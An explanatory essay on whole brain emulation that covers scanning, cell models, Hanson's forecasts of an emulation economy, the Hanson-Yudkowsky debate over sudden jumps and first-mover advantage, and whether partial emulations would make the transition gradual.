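# Brain Emulation and the Economy: How Sudden and How Predictable the Change Would Be

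## What is a brain emulation, and what would count as a sudden change?

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Most work in artificial intelligence tries to design or train a mind, whereas emulation would copy an existing one. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic idea as scanning a brain's structure in detail, then using the scan to build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. No one has yet done this for a human brain. Older writing calls an emulation an "upload", and Robin Hanson, the economist who began the discussion of its economic effects, calls it an "em".

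Hanson explains the idea through ordinary software. Suppose a company depends on a program that runs only on an obsolete machine. Its programmers can study what the program does, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same job. Or they can write an emulator, which makes a new machine behave like the old one, and run the original program unchanged. Writing the emulator takes close knowledge of the old machine but almost none of the program. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares designing AI from scratch to rewriting the program, and copying a brain to porting it, or moving it to a new machine. "One can port software without understanding it", Hanson wrote, so long as one understands the language of the original. In a brain, the equivalent of that language is how the cells behave. He later told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*,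 that engineers would need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the cells together produce thought.

The comparison between brains and computers is imperfect because programmers can ignore the voltages inside a chip only because its designers kept the electronics and the logic separate, and nobody designed the brain that way. Emulation requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning a level of detail somewhere between the atom and the whole brain below which finer details don't matter to the larger behaviour. Lasers have such a level, so physicists can predict their light without following every atom, but turbulent fluids don't. If brains resemble turbulence in this respect, emulation is infeasible. Hanson thought a good enough model should exist, because ordinary physics is local and brains stay stable under small disturbances, though he granted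 that it might be hard to find. His view is reasonable, but only experiment can settle the question. Sandberg and Bostrom also qualify the claim that emulation requires no understanding of the brain, since a team must know enough about how brains function to decide what to record and to tell whether the emulation works.

A model can imitate a person without emulating one, and Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference mathematically. If x(t) is the state of a brain at time t and I is its input, a rule f produces the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into outward behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A simulation reproduces O(t), within some tolerance, using any internal rule F. It counts as an emulation only if F = f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this with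 a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model will pick up the writer's style and opinions. If it is asked about a childhood memory that never went into the diary, though, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. This matters to employers because a good deal of skilled work consists of cases that no record covers.

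Even an excellent emulation would not behave exactly like its original, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that the emulation stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. Fidelity, the closeness of the match, thus comes in degrees. Their scale of success runs from an inventory of brain parts, through a model that shows generic human behaviour, to one that is recognisably a particular individual. They place an emulation that can fill a social role, for example by doing every task in some normal human job, near the top, and this is the level that matters for wages. They treat whether the emulation is conscious, or is the same person as the original, as separate questions, and an emulation could displace workers whatever the answers.

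### What building one requires

Scanning means recording which cells of a particular brain connect to which, and how strongly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Under the usual plan, which destroys the brain, technicians would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under a microscope. Software would then trace the cells from slice to slice. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, compares the result to the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers that store what the network learned in training. The person's memories and skills would have to come from the scan. It may also have to capture some chemistry, because synapses that look identical can contain different receptor proteins.

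Cell models are the rules for how each type of brain cell responds to its inputs and changes over time. They have to cover very different timescales. A neuron reacts to a signal within milliseconds, its connections strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain grows new connections and prunes old ones over days and weeks. With only the fast rules, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form a memory. Each new person needs a new scan, but the cell models may be closer to a single expense for the whole field because, according to the same memo, most differences between individuals are in the wiring.

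The third requirement is a computer with enough memory to hold the model, processors to move it forward in time, and fast links between the processors, because cells in distant parts of the brain signal to each other. How much computing this takes depends heavily on the cell models. Treating a neuron as a single point takes roughly a hundredth of the computation needed to follow its branches separately. The emulation also needs a body, simulated or robotic. Hanson expected an emulation cut off from the world to go mad, but thought crude eyes and fingers would be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics. Progress in computing cannot make up for a missing scan or a missing cell model, and how abruptly emulations would arrive depends partly on which of the three technologies matures last.

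### What an owner could do with one

People take a long time to produce, and Hanson (2012) treated this as a main limit on economic growth in his Singularity Summit talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*. He reasoned that factories can make machines very quickly, but a worker with a thousand machines produces little more than a worker with five hundred. Emulations would remove the limit, because a copy starts work with everything the original had learned. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines training an emulation for one job and then copying it a million times. Labour would then have the cost structure of software, with a large outlay for the first trained worker and little more than the price of hardware for each one after that. The copies would be separate workers, identical at first but less alike as their experiences differed.

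An emulation can also run faster or slower than a human brain. Hanson assumes that cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, up to perhaps ten million times the human rate. On that assumption, speed does not make labour cheaper, since a thousand hours of an emulation's thought cost the same whether they take six weeks or an afternoon. A faster emulation costs more per calendar hour but finishes sooner. Subjective time is time as the emulation lives it; at ten times human speed, one calendar year holds ten subjective years. Speed can also ease coordination. Hanson pictures a firm of 341 people in which each boss manages four people. One emulation running 21 times faster could replace the top 21 managers, so fewer meetings would be needed.

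Finally, an owner can save an emulation's state like any other file and start it again later, perhaps on another continent. A backup protects against accidents and can also preserve a worker who is fully trained and not yet tired. In Hanson's example, a thousand copies of a plumber go out each morning, each to a different two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The remaining copy has the rest of the day off. He remembers an easy life of two hours' work a day, although the copies together spend almost all their time working.

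Other advanced AI, which people train or program without copying a brain, would share all of this because it is also software. But an emulation would start with a human personality and human skills on its first day.

### Three things people mean by "sudden"

In 1994 Hanson predicted "a sharp transition", which he dated to when money begins to flow into making emulations in large numbers. The phrase combines several events that need not happen at the same time.

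One kind of sudden change is a jump in what the technology can do. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a series on disagreements about AI risk, counts progress as discontinuous when it comes much faster than the earlier trend suggested. For example, a laboratory might work for twenty years on brain models that produce only incoherent speech, then make one correction and have a model that can hold a conversation.

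Economists would look at wages and output instead. A common measure is doubling time, the time an economy takes to double in size. Hanson puts it at about fifteen years today and thinks emulations could cut it to a month, a week or less.

"Sudden" can also describe a single group getting so far ahead that nobody else can catch up. In the exchange around Hanson's blog post *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a project with the first cheap emulations could use them to improve emulation further and leave its rivals behind. Hanson replied that the technology was no more winner-take-all than most others that cut costs.

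A sudden jump in capability, a large lead for one developer, and a rapid fall in wages can each happen without the other two. Suppose a university, after decades of failure, gets an emulated accountant working overnight, publishes the method, and finds that an hour of the emulation's time costs $50,000. (The 2026 memo puts the running cost of a human emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.) Capability has jumped, but no accountant loses a job, and every rival can use the method. Now suppose instead that dozens of firms improve their emulated accountants a little each year, while the price falls gradually until it drops below the human wage. Salaries then collapse within a year, although capability never jumped and no firm leads. Or suppose that one firm holds the only good scans, improves its product steadily, and sells to a profession whose regulators admit emulations one speciality at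 a time. That firm is far ahead of its rivals, but salaries fall over a generation.

Separating the meanings also clarifies the best-known dispute, between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk who was his main opponent in the 2008 debate. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which covers advanced AI in general, classifies Hanson as expecting no jump in capability, an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, and capable systems spread among many owners. It classifies Yudkowsky as expecting a jump, growth that keeps accelerating, and capable systems concentrated among very few owners. Both expect drastic economic change, but they disagree about how it starts and who ends up in control of it.

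The word "slow" is similarly confusing. Many writers use it for smooth progress, but *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* points out that smooth progress may well take less calendar time than abrupt progress. If each partial advance in AI helps to produce the next, progress speeds up early, whereas a technology that is useful only when finished does nothing to speed up its own development. How sudden a change seems also depends on how fast the observer thinks. An emulation running 52,000 times faster than a human would experience a thousand subjective years in the week it takes a fast-growing economy to double. Hanson expects the fastest emulations to feel that they live in a very stable world, but humans would experience the same growth as an upheaval.

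### Predicting a person and predicting a society

A change can be both sudden and foreseeable. Hanson compared the arrival of emulations to the crack of dawn, sudden but with clear consequences. But two different things might be foreseeable here, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

The first thing to predict is how a single emulated person will behave. If fidelity is high, the emulation acts like the original, so people who knew the original already have a good idea of what to expect, without needing a theory of the brain. In Hanson's picture, a few hundred originals supply most of the population, so nearly everyone an emulation meets is a copy of somebody familiar. "You don't know this George," he told his audience, but "you know George." However, the original never lived as one of a million copies or ran at a thousand times normal speed, and knowing him is a less reliable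 guide the more an emulation's conditions differ from anything he experienced.

Hanson uses standard economics to address a separate problem, how a whole society of emulations would work. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation, treats each emulation as a unit that nobody can take apart or merge with another, and works out wages, city sizes and the structure of firms from supply and demand. An economist can forecast that many new workers will push down pay without knowing any of them, while somebody who knows every member of a committee may still be unable to predict its vote. Hanson also restricts his forecasts to a period after the transition, "once things have settled down a bit", so they cover little of the transition itself, which matters most to anyone asking how sudden the change would be.

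Hanson's original argument also applies only if emulations come before other human-level AI, as its title states. He thought designing intelligence might be one of the hardest tasks engineers ever face, so computers as powerful as a brain would arrive well before anyone knew how to program them to think. He called this an impression from nine years in AI research and noted that many of his colleagues disagreed. The economics depends on this condition because human minds stay scarce, and copies of them worth paying for, as long as nothing else can do what they do. Hanson expected the era of emulations to end once AI could match people at a competitive hardware cost. Later writers have questioned whether that era would begin at all, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* judges it unlikely that emulation will arrive first.

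## Why might an almost finished emulation be worth nothing?

Most technologies are worth something even while they work poorly. Early aeroplanes flew short distances, and early translation software gave readers the gist of a page. But scanning and modelling might improve steadily for decades without producing an emulation good enough to hire, until one more improvement produced a worker as able as the person whose brain it copied. Emulation would then have a threshold, a level of quality or cost at which a small further improvement makes it much more useful. Hanson, who usually argues against sudden jumps in technology, thinks emulation does have such a threshold.

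### The exchange in 2011

Hanson said so in June 2011, when he debated Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the transcript. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion, a period in which machines rapidly improve their own intelligence, would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Hanson opposed it. He argued that innovations mostly come in many small pieces from many places, and that the pieces leak between competitors, so one team rarely gets far ahead on everything. He compared intelligence to the quality of New York, which consists of thousands of little things and can't be found in any one spot.

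An audience member then asked whether an object from a thousand years in the future, powerful enough to take over today's world, would come from one group or from the whole economy. Hanson replied that he should admit that emulation was one concrete scenario that fitted Yudkowsky's concerns. An emulation is useless to its makers until it functions, he said, and once it does, "it works as well as any of you".

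Yudkowsky restated this as a curve with a step in it. Laboratories all over the world gradually improve their emulation technology, but the quality of the emulations stays near zero and then leaps. He imagined a laboratory with a scanner very like everyone else's, but with one extra year of work that would let it absorb everything in a person's head. Hanson agreed and compared this to a signal from aliens that nobody on Earth can decode. It sounds like noise until somebody works out the code, and from then on people can learn the aliens' technical secrets.

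Yudkowsky said that dialling 90% of his telephone number correctly does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky. He made this comparison as he turned to chimpanzees, which are close relatives of humans but do no science. Hanson accepted the comparison but doubted that it explained chimpanzees. He thought they were held back by a lack of the social instincts needed to work with others.

Both comparisons involve codes in which a near miss is no better than a random guess. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches a stranger who is no more like Yudkowsky than if every digit had been wrong. Much other information degrades gradually. A slightly blurred photograph still shows who is in it, and a voice on a bad line can still be understood. So the comparisons illustrate what a threshold would be, but they give no independent reason to think that a brain has one.

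### What the step looks like in numbers

A hypothetical example shows how steady improvement can produce a sudden jump. If an emulation has 100 parts, each part works independently with probability p, and the whole fails if any part fails, then the whole works with probability p^100. At 90% reliability per part, the whole works about 0.003% of the time, or one attempt in 38,000. At 99% it works about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. A team that had spent years raising the reliability of each part from 50% to 90% would still have an emulation that almost never worked, and nearly all the reward would come from the last few percentage points.

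The calculation assumes that the emulation works only if every part does. The last column of the table shows the result if at least 90 of the 100 parts have to work.

| Reliability of each part | Chance that all 100 work | Chance that at least 90 work |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | almost zero | about 10% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 58% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 99% | 37% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 90% | almost 100% |

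If an emulation can still work when a few parts fail, its value jumps at a lower level of reliability, but the jump is still sudden. Value rises gradually only if quality comes in degrees, so that an emulation with 85 working parts is a somewhat worse worker than one with 95.

Even a steep curve need not mean a quick change. If an emulation needs all 100 of its parts to work, and researchers halve the share of failing parts every two years, the chance that it works takes about nine years to rise from 10% to 90%. With a thousand parts, or a million, the rise starts later but lasts about as long. For the chance to jump suddenly, the errors must either fall fast or be connected.

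Errors in different parts of an emulation may well be connected. Mistakes in tracing a scan are probably scattered about the brain, and scattered mistakes can partly cancel. A wrong rule for one type of cell is worse, because it affects every cell of that type in every brain scanned. If one such rule is enough to ruin an emulation, every attempt fails until somebody corrects it, and afterwards most attempts may succeed. Working emulations would then arrive more abruptly than if the parts failed independently.

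### How brains fail

People can lose a substantial amount of brain tissue to a stroke, a tumour or surgery and still think and speak. This is strong evidence that a brain, unlike a telephone number, can still work with parts missing. The location of the damage matters a great deal, since a small injury in the brainstem can kill while a larger one elsewhere may go unnoticed for years. So some parts are close to indispensable but many are not, and an emulation missing a few regions might be impaired in the way a patient with brain damage is.

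An injured brain is a poor model of a bad emulation in two ways. First, the cells that survive an injury still behave correctly, whereas every cell in a bad emulation might be slightly wrong. A general anaesthetic is perhaps the closer comparison, because it leaves the wiring in place but changes how cells respond to their signals, and it stops thought entirely. Second, patients recover partly because the remaining brain relearns what it has lost, which an early emulation might be unable to do.

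Neuroscientists do not yet know which details an emulation can leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question. They list hormones, the rules by which connections change, and glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, among the details that might be necessary. They also list neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond and play a large part in mood and attention. Most brain models omit neuromodulatory signals. There are hundreds of these signals, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them.

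Errors of this kind may do more harm than a missing patch of cortex because they can build up. Suppose an emulation's learning rule wrongly strengthened a connection by 1% each day and nothing corrected it. After a year the connection would be nearly forty times too strong. Real brains can correct such drift, but an emulation could do so only if its designers had found the mechanisms and modelled them correctly. A fault in emotion could be just as damaging for an employer, because an emulation that reasons perfectly well but never feels that anything is worth finishing would not be much use.

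Evidence from small animals suggests instead that emulations would improve gradually. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built on the wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly span its entire brain and have correctly predicted how circuits behave in feeding and grooming. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce some of its basic behaviours. None of these models scores well on every measure the report applies, but they already work in part, unlike a phone number with several wrong digits. However, feeding and grooming are short, stereotyped actions, and modelling them correctly for a few seconds does not show that an emulation could stay sane for a month.

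The same authors grade a model's behaviour on several scales, including how long its learning lasts, from seconds to years, and whether it copes with situations unlike those used to build it. These scales suggest that an emulation could improve gradually in some abilities and suddenly in others. It might see, talk and remember tolerably well, and improve every year, yet still break down after an afternoon's work. Employers would gain little from such an emulation, so the jump in economic usefulness would still come. But it would not surprise anyone who had followed the field, because talking, forgetful versions would have been publicly known for years.

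Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, a short note on the 2011 exchange, raises a related doubt about whether a general argument for smooth progress applies to emulation. The argument is that before someone makes a good version of a thing, they make a crappy one. Crappy emulations will almost certainly exist, and *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that nobody can reach a whole emulation without producing partial ones first. The threshold argument depends on the much stronger claim that hardly anyone would pay for them, which Hanson asserted in the debate without defending at length.

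### A working emulation may still cost too much

Besides the fidelity threshold, where an emulation becomes accurate enough to do a job, there is a cost threshold, where an hour of its work becomes cheaper than an hour of a person's. Hanson separated the two when Yudkowsky pressed him for a probability. He said that if computing were still expensive when the first emulation worked, "it wouldn't give you this huge economic power". Yudkowsky agreed that there would be few copies at first, but pointed out that the laboratory would still have absorbed the contents of a brain all at once.

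The gap between the thresholds could be long. If the cost of the $50,000-an-hour accountant halved every two years, it would take about twenty years to fall to $50 an hour. But if computing had already become very cheap, a laboratory might cross both thresholds within months. Hanson worried about this possibility of a computing overhang.

The first successful emulation may be expensive, because a team unsure which details matter can include more of them and pay for the extra computation. It could, for example, model neurons as branching structures instead of points and simulate more of the brain's chemistry. Once the emulation works, engineers can remove details one by one to see which are needed. Hanson expected them to do this, and described hacking emulations "to take out the inefficiencies and speed them up". A team with enough money could therefore build an accurate emulation before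 anyone knows how to make a cheap one, at least if what it lacks is computing power rather than knowledge.

The cost at which an emulation becomes worth using would also differ between occupations. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, considers whether machines would suddenly become valuable on overtaking people, and finds the idea weak. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) People differ widely in skill, and a machine's advantage over them varies from task to task. The same would apply to emulations. At $400 an hour, an emulated specialist in tax law might find clients while an emulated gardener would not, so emulations would enter one occupation after another as their cost fell. The time between these entries would depend on the spread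 of wages and on how fast the cost fell.

### How often technologies jump

In *Discontinuous paths*, a note for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts observes that technology almost always progresses fairly smoothly, and suggests emulation as an unusual exception because its design would be copied. Engineers who design a machine have to find each improvement themselves, and each one gives them a slightly better machine. Engineers who copy a brain would be "stealing" a finished design. Grace imagines an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby. Its neighbours could get steadily better at picking locks without gaining any nanotechnology, and then suddenly gain a great deal of it.

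The comparison omits that neuroscientists learn how brains work while they are learning to copy them. They may reproduce some of a brain's abilities, or find cheaper ways to model it, well before they can copy the whole. Grace also raises a doubt about her own reasoning. Many people expect a jump from AI that engineers design too, for entirely different reasons, and she wonders whether that is a coincidence. People may just find it easy to think up reasons for jumps.

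AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded up to 2020) examines 38 historical trends for sudden jumps, among them building heights, chess ratings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measures a jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now stands at 800, it has made a century's progress in five years and is 95 years ahead of schedule. The researchers found ten events that put a trend more than a hundred years ahead and that they judged to be clear breaks with the past. About a third of the trends contained at least one such break, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain them, so they treat the figure as a loose upper bound. Only 1.4% of new data points were breaks of this size.

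Those numbers make a large jump a poor default guess for any technology. But several of the exceptions had thresholds that seem similar to what Hanson described. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic this way. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed was no use on that route until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. If the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The jump was large because speed had kept improving while range held the planes back. Scanning or cell models could hold emulation back in the same way while computing keeps getting cheaper.

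The same history shows that a jump can be foreseeable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out extremely fast. Grace notes that anyone in the 1950s who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted that the speed of intercontinental attack would jump when rockets reached the necessary range. Emulation is harder to forecast because nobody knows its equivalent of the 1,600-mile range. Researchers can count the neurons they have traced, but they cannot say how accurate an emulation must be.

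A technology may also improve suddenly on one measure and barely improve on others. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of short messages about two thousand years ahead of the previous trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month, and it was eight years before another one worked. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in destruction per dollar.

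AI Impacts gives a general reason to expect this. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, gunmakers would know what such a gun was worth and would spend heavily to build one early, when it still cost nearly a hundred times as much as an ordinary gun. Muzzle speed would jump, but value for money would hardly change. Similarly, investors who understood what a working emulation was worth would pay for one long before it was cheap. The argument weakens if they can't tell how far away the threshold is. A gunmaker can measure 400 metres a second and see that there are 100 to go, but a laboratory whose emulation produces gibberish can't tell whether it has one wrong rule to fix or fifty. Investors might then wait until somebody else succeeds, and computing would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

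AI Impacts also excludes from its count any measure that starts from zero, since the first of anything is an infinite improvement on none. "Hours of paid work done by emulations" is such a measure, and it will jump on the first day regardless. The broader measure is the price of an hour of skilled work from any source. People already supply that work, so an emulation at $50,000 an hour would not change the price. The price would jump only if emulations were already cheap to run when they crossed the fidelity threshold.

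The low base rate is therefore stronger evidence against a sudden fall in the price of labour than against a sudden technical success. Emulation could more plausibly succeed suddenly than most inventions could, because the finished design already exists and a copyist need not sell inferior versions along the way. But this still depends on near-copies being useless. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting data on wiring, activity and chemistry from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and flies to find out which ingredients a faithful emulation needs. If a model fly behaves a little more like a real fly with each ingredient researchers add, Yudkowsky's comparison to a telephone number is wrong, at least for flies.

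## Would partial emulations be useful enough to smooth the arrival?

Whether people would pay for an unfinished emulation depends on what it lacks, though Hanson thought hardly anyone would. One might accurately model a single brain region, and another might be a whole brain that can talk but can't learn. They would sell to different people, and only some of those sales would make the arrival of full emulation more gradual.

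### Regions and animals

A model of one brain region or circuit could not do a person's job, but it might show how a drug or an injury changes how the circuit behaves. That would interest drug companies, hospitals and the agencies that fund medical research. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *Daedalus*, expect AI to make predictive models of neural circuits possible and to find subtle "fingerprints" of neurological and psychiatric disease in the brain's wiring. A participant in *Digital people could make AI safer*, an online discussion of emulation, suggests that the same neuroscience could produce fast brain-computer interfaces long before it produced an emulated person.

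These markets are plausible, but a circuit model would have to compete with living tissue. Scientists already grow organoids, small clumps of human neurons, and experiment on them as stand-ins for a brain. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue that included Anders Sandberg, discusses a plan to emulate human brains before 2040. One participant looked for attempts to emulate an organoid and found that nobody was really trying.

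An emulated animal would be useful mainly as a test of whether emulation works. Researchers could teach a worm where to forage, scan it, and see whether the emulated worm remembered. A drug company might pay for an emulated mouse that it could restart from the same state a thousand times, if it trusted the emulation to reproduce the mouse's chemistry accurately. Governments and philanthropists seem more likely to pay, and some might have other reasons to do so. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne want maps of the deep-brain structures behind reward, self-control and social behaviour, which existing partial maps leave out. They hope that understanding these circuits will help AI developers design better reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour during training.

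None of these products would replace many workers. A pharmaceutical firm that bought a very good model of the hippocampus would still need its chemists.

### A mind that cannot learn

A whole human brain with fixed connections comes much closer to being a worker. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that most demonstrations of brain emulation, and most studies of whether human emulation is feasible, leave out learning in this way. The researcher known as davidad, who proposed the plan in the 2023 dialogue, expected emulations made by any process he knew of to be unable to learn or form memories. The dialogue compares them to H.M., who could not form new long-term memories after brain surgery. H.M. could still pick up some manual skills with practice, so an emulation with every connection fixed would be less able to learn than he was.

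Commenters on the dialogue disagreed about what such a mind could do. One pointed out that people manage a good deal without changing their synapses. Someone who has never thought about an upside-down purple tree can immediately answer questions about one by combining things they already know. But the commenter thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already do that about as well as a person. Another commenter raised a harder case, in which an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist is emulated just before walking into the exam. This commenter guessed that the emulation would do well even without the ability to learn. The first had no firm opinion, but replied that the medallist had done most of the relevant learning in the weeks and months before the exam. By the same reasoning, an emulation of the physicist Edward Witten would know far more string theory than GPT-4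 but still be unable to write groundbreaking papers, because that requires building new knowledge on top of other new knowledge.

AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, so the emulated medallist would now have a cheap competitor even at Olympiad problems. The emulation would also be expensive to run, even without the ability to learn. The 2026 memo estimates that learning roughly doubles the arithmetic and memory each synapse needs, so leaving it out might halve the running cost, to around $10,000 an hour or more.

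Some emulations would fall between a frozen brain and a complete one, behaving normally for a while and then going wrong. How much work one could do depends on how long it stays coherent and how long it takes to understand the job. If reading the instructions takes b hours and the emulation lasts T hours, it spends a fraction 1 − b/T of its life on useful work. For a job with a ten-minute briefing, an emulation that lasts eleven minutes is useful for 9% of the time, and one that lasts an hour for 83%. For a job with an eight-hour briefing, the useful share is 6% if the emulation lasts eight and a half hours and 50% if it lasts sixteen. Each job therefore has a fairly sharp threshold for how long an emulation must last to be useful, but the thresholds vary widely because some jobs need much more background than others. An employer could avoid repeating the briefing by saving a copy that had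 just finished it, but only if the copy can remember what it read.

Commenters on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post, discussed how long each copy would need to last for many short-lived copies to do very hard research by passing work to one another. The post's author was quite sceptical that two or thirty minutes would be enough. They found five or ten hours just about plausible, though this might be a hundred or ten thousand times less efficient than having people do the work, and thought a month was probably enough. They suggested asking scientists whether, if they had written the best notes they could halfway through a six-month project, their colleagues could have finished it from the notes in four and a half months.

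Employers could use that question too, because the answer would show how much of a job is in the worker's head. The author also guessed that an emulation that stayed human for six months would be about as hard to build as one that stayed human indefinitely. If so, the market for short-lived emulations might grow gradually to include jobs that take days, then expand suddenly to nearly all other jobs.

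### A rough copy of a person

An emulation could also learn normally but differ from its original. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* allows for this, according to Katja Grace's 2014 summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. A low-fidelity copy might do some human tasks but be alien in other respects.

Drugs give some idea of how much error an employer could accept. According to the memo, small molecular changes can noticeably alter how people learn and feel. Antidepressants affect emotional processing, and sedatives such as benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories. The memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble its original on long-term medication, but that a worse one might be "effectively drunk or insane". The milder case isn't much of an obstacle to employment, since millions of people work while taking antidepressants. If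 most errors in an emulation have effects of this size, rough copies would be worth hiring and would improve with use. According to the post, the errors would probably be worse, because whole parts of the brain's dynamics would be missing or distorted. An emulation might fail to form concepts, or not feel dread about things that ought to frighten it.

Rough copies might be much cheaper than accurate ones. Engineers could train a neural network to imitate an emulation, a process called distillation, and run the network instead. The memo cites an estimate that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work, about a thousandth of what a detailed simulation needs. If distillation cut computation by that much and the price fell in proportion, a worker that cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour would cost $20 to $80, which is within the range of ordinary wages. However,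 even if the estimate is right, engineers might not be able to find such a network. According to the memo, distillation would also probably work better for predicting the next few seconds of behaviour than for predicting how a person's beliefs change over months. And engineers would need a working emulation to imitate, so distillation could smooth the fall in price only after the first technical success.

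Engineers could skip detailed emulation and train a network directly on recordings of brain activity. Participants in the 2023 dialogue thought this might work somewhat better than training on human writing, since brain activity reveals more about how people arrive at what they write. They worried that the network would learn to produce the same activity in a different way from the brain, and would behave unpredictably in new situations. A company that wanted cheap labour might not mind, as long as the work was good.

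### Would early revenue make the change gradual?

In the more hopeful account, partial emulations earn money, the money pays for better ones, and emulation arrives earlier and in stages. The sums involved make this hard. According to the memo, current spending on emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and fewer than 500 people work on it. The memo also quotes a guess by Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of the field, that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and the first human one tens of billions. Suppose circuit models and emulated mice brought in $100 million a year, and their makers spent a fifth of it on further research. That $20 million would be comparable to the whole field's present budget, but it would take 500 years to add up to $10 billion. To raise the same amount in twenty years, sales would have to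 reach $2.5 billion a year.

Early customers could also help by making the equipment cheaper. The 2023 dialogue estimates that scanning a human brain within ten years by one method would take about 600,000 microscopes, or $120 billion at $200,000 each. The participants imagined a project starting with six, using them on small test systems, then buying sixty for larger ones, and so on. Prices of manufactured goods often fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. If microscopes became 20% cheaper with each doubling, the last of the 600,000 would cost about 1.4% as much as the first. A steady demand for scans of organoids, insects and mice could pay for many of the early doublings.

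But an earlier arrival need not be more gradual. If hospitals and drug companies pay for better scanners, human emulation comes sooner, but nobody's wages fall in the meantime. The economy might then have less warning than if emulation had developed slowly with little funding. Revenue from partial emulations would smooth the change only if it came from work that people are now paid to do, so that each improvement replaced a few more workers.

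Investors may also pay without waiting for revenue, but those with the most money seem much more interested in learning the brain's methods than in copying anybody. The 2026 post describes Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to collect data at several scales to help discover "the core algorithm" of the brain. It also describes Astera Neuro, a group with a similar plan and similar funding. Each has more than ten times what the memo says the world spends on emulation in a year.

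### The argument that other AI would benefit first

In 2014, Grace compared emulation to picking the lock on an advanced civilisation's technology. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* that there is a continuum between learning useful principles from a brain and copying it in detail. Better understanding could make emulations cheaper to run, reproduce some human abilities separately, or suggest ideas for other AI, all before an emulation was cheap enough to replace people. Christiano still guessed that emulation was particularly likely to bring a big jump, but he also thought emulation somewhat unlikely to happen at all, because AI progress would speed up as people learned more from the brain.

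He said the jump would still happen if neuroscientists understood brains very badly when scanning and computing became good enough to run one. Grace replied that she would expect a jump over much of the continuum, wherever copying was still a large part of the work. She revised her analogy to a civilisation with many locked boxes, whose people get the whole technology once they have opened enough of them and understood enough of what was inside. She could not think of anything else that people try to copy from an animal without understanding it, and found this "perhaps telling".

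*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops the second half of Christiano's thought. Its author, who disclaims any expertise in neuroscience, thinks a true emulation, meaning a program that behaves "truly as a human" even over long periods, would be extremely valuable. In the author's view, the harm would come from partial emulations, defined very broadly as anything that embodies some aspect of what makes human brains powerful. A model of one neuron would count if it stayed accurate for long enough. The term also covers the tools and knowledge needed to make such things.

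The author argues that researchers will solve the problems of emulation at different times because the problems vary so much. Deep parts of the brain are harder to reach, some cells are rarer than others, and processes take anywhere from milliseconds to days. Researchers will therefore have some of the pieces for many years before they have them all. The author thinks it possible but very unlikely that a scanning project would get no data for the first 95% of the research and then all of it at once.

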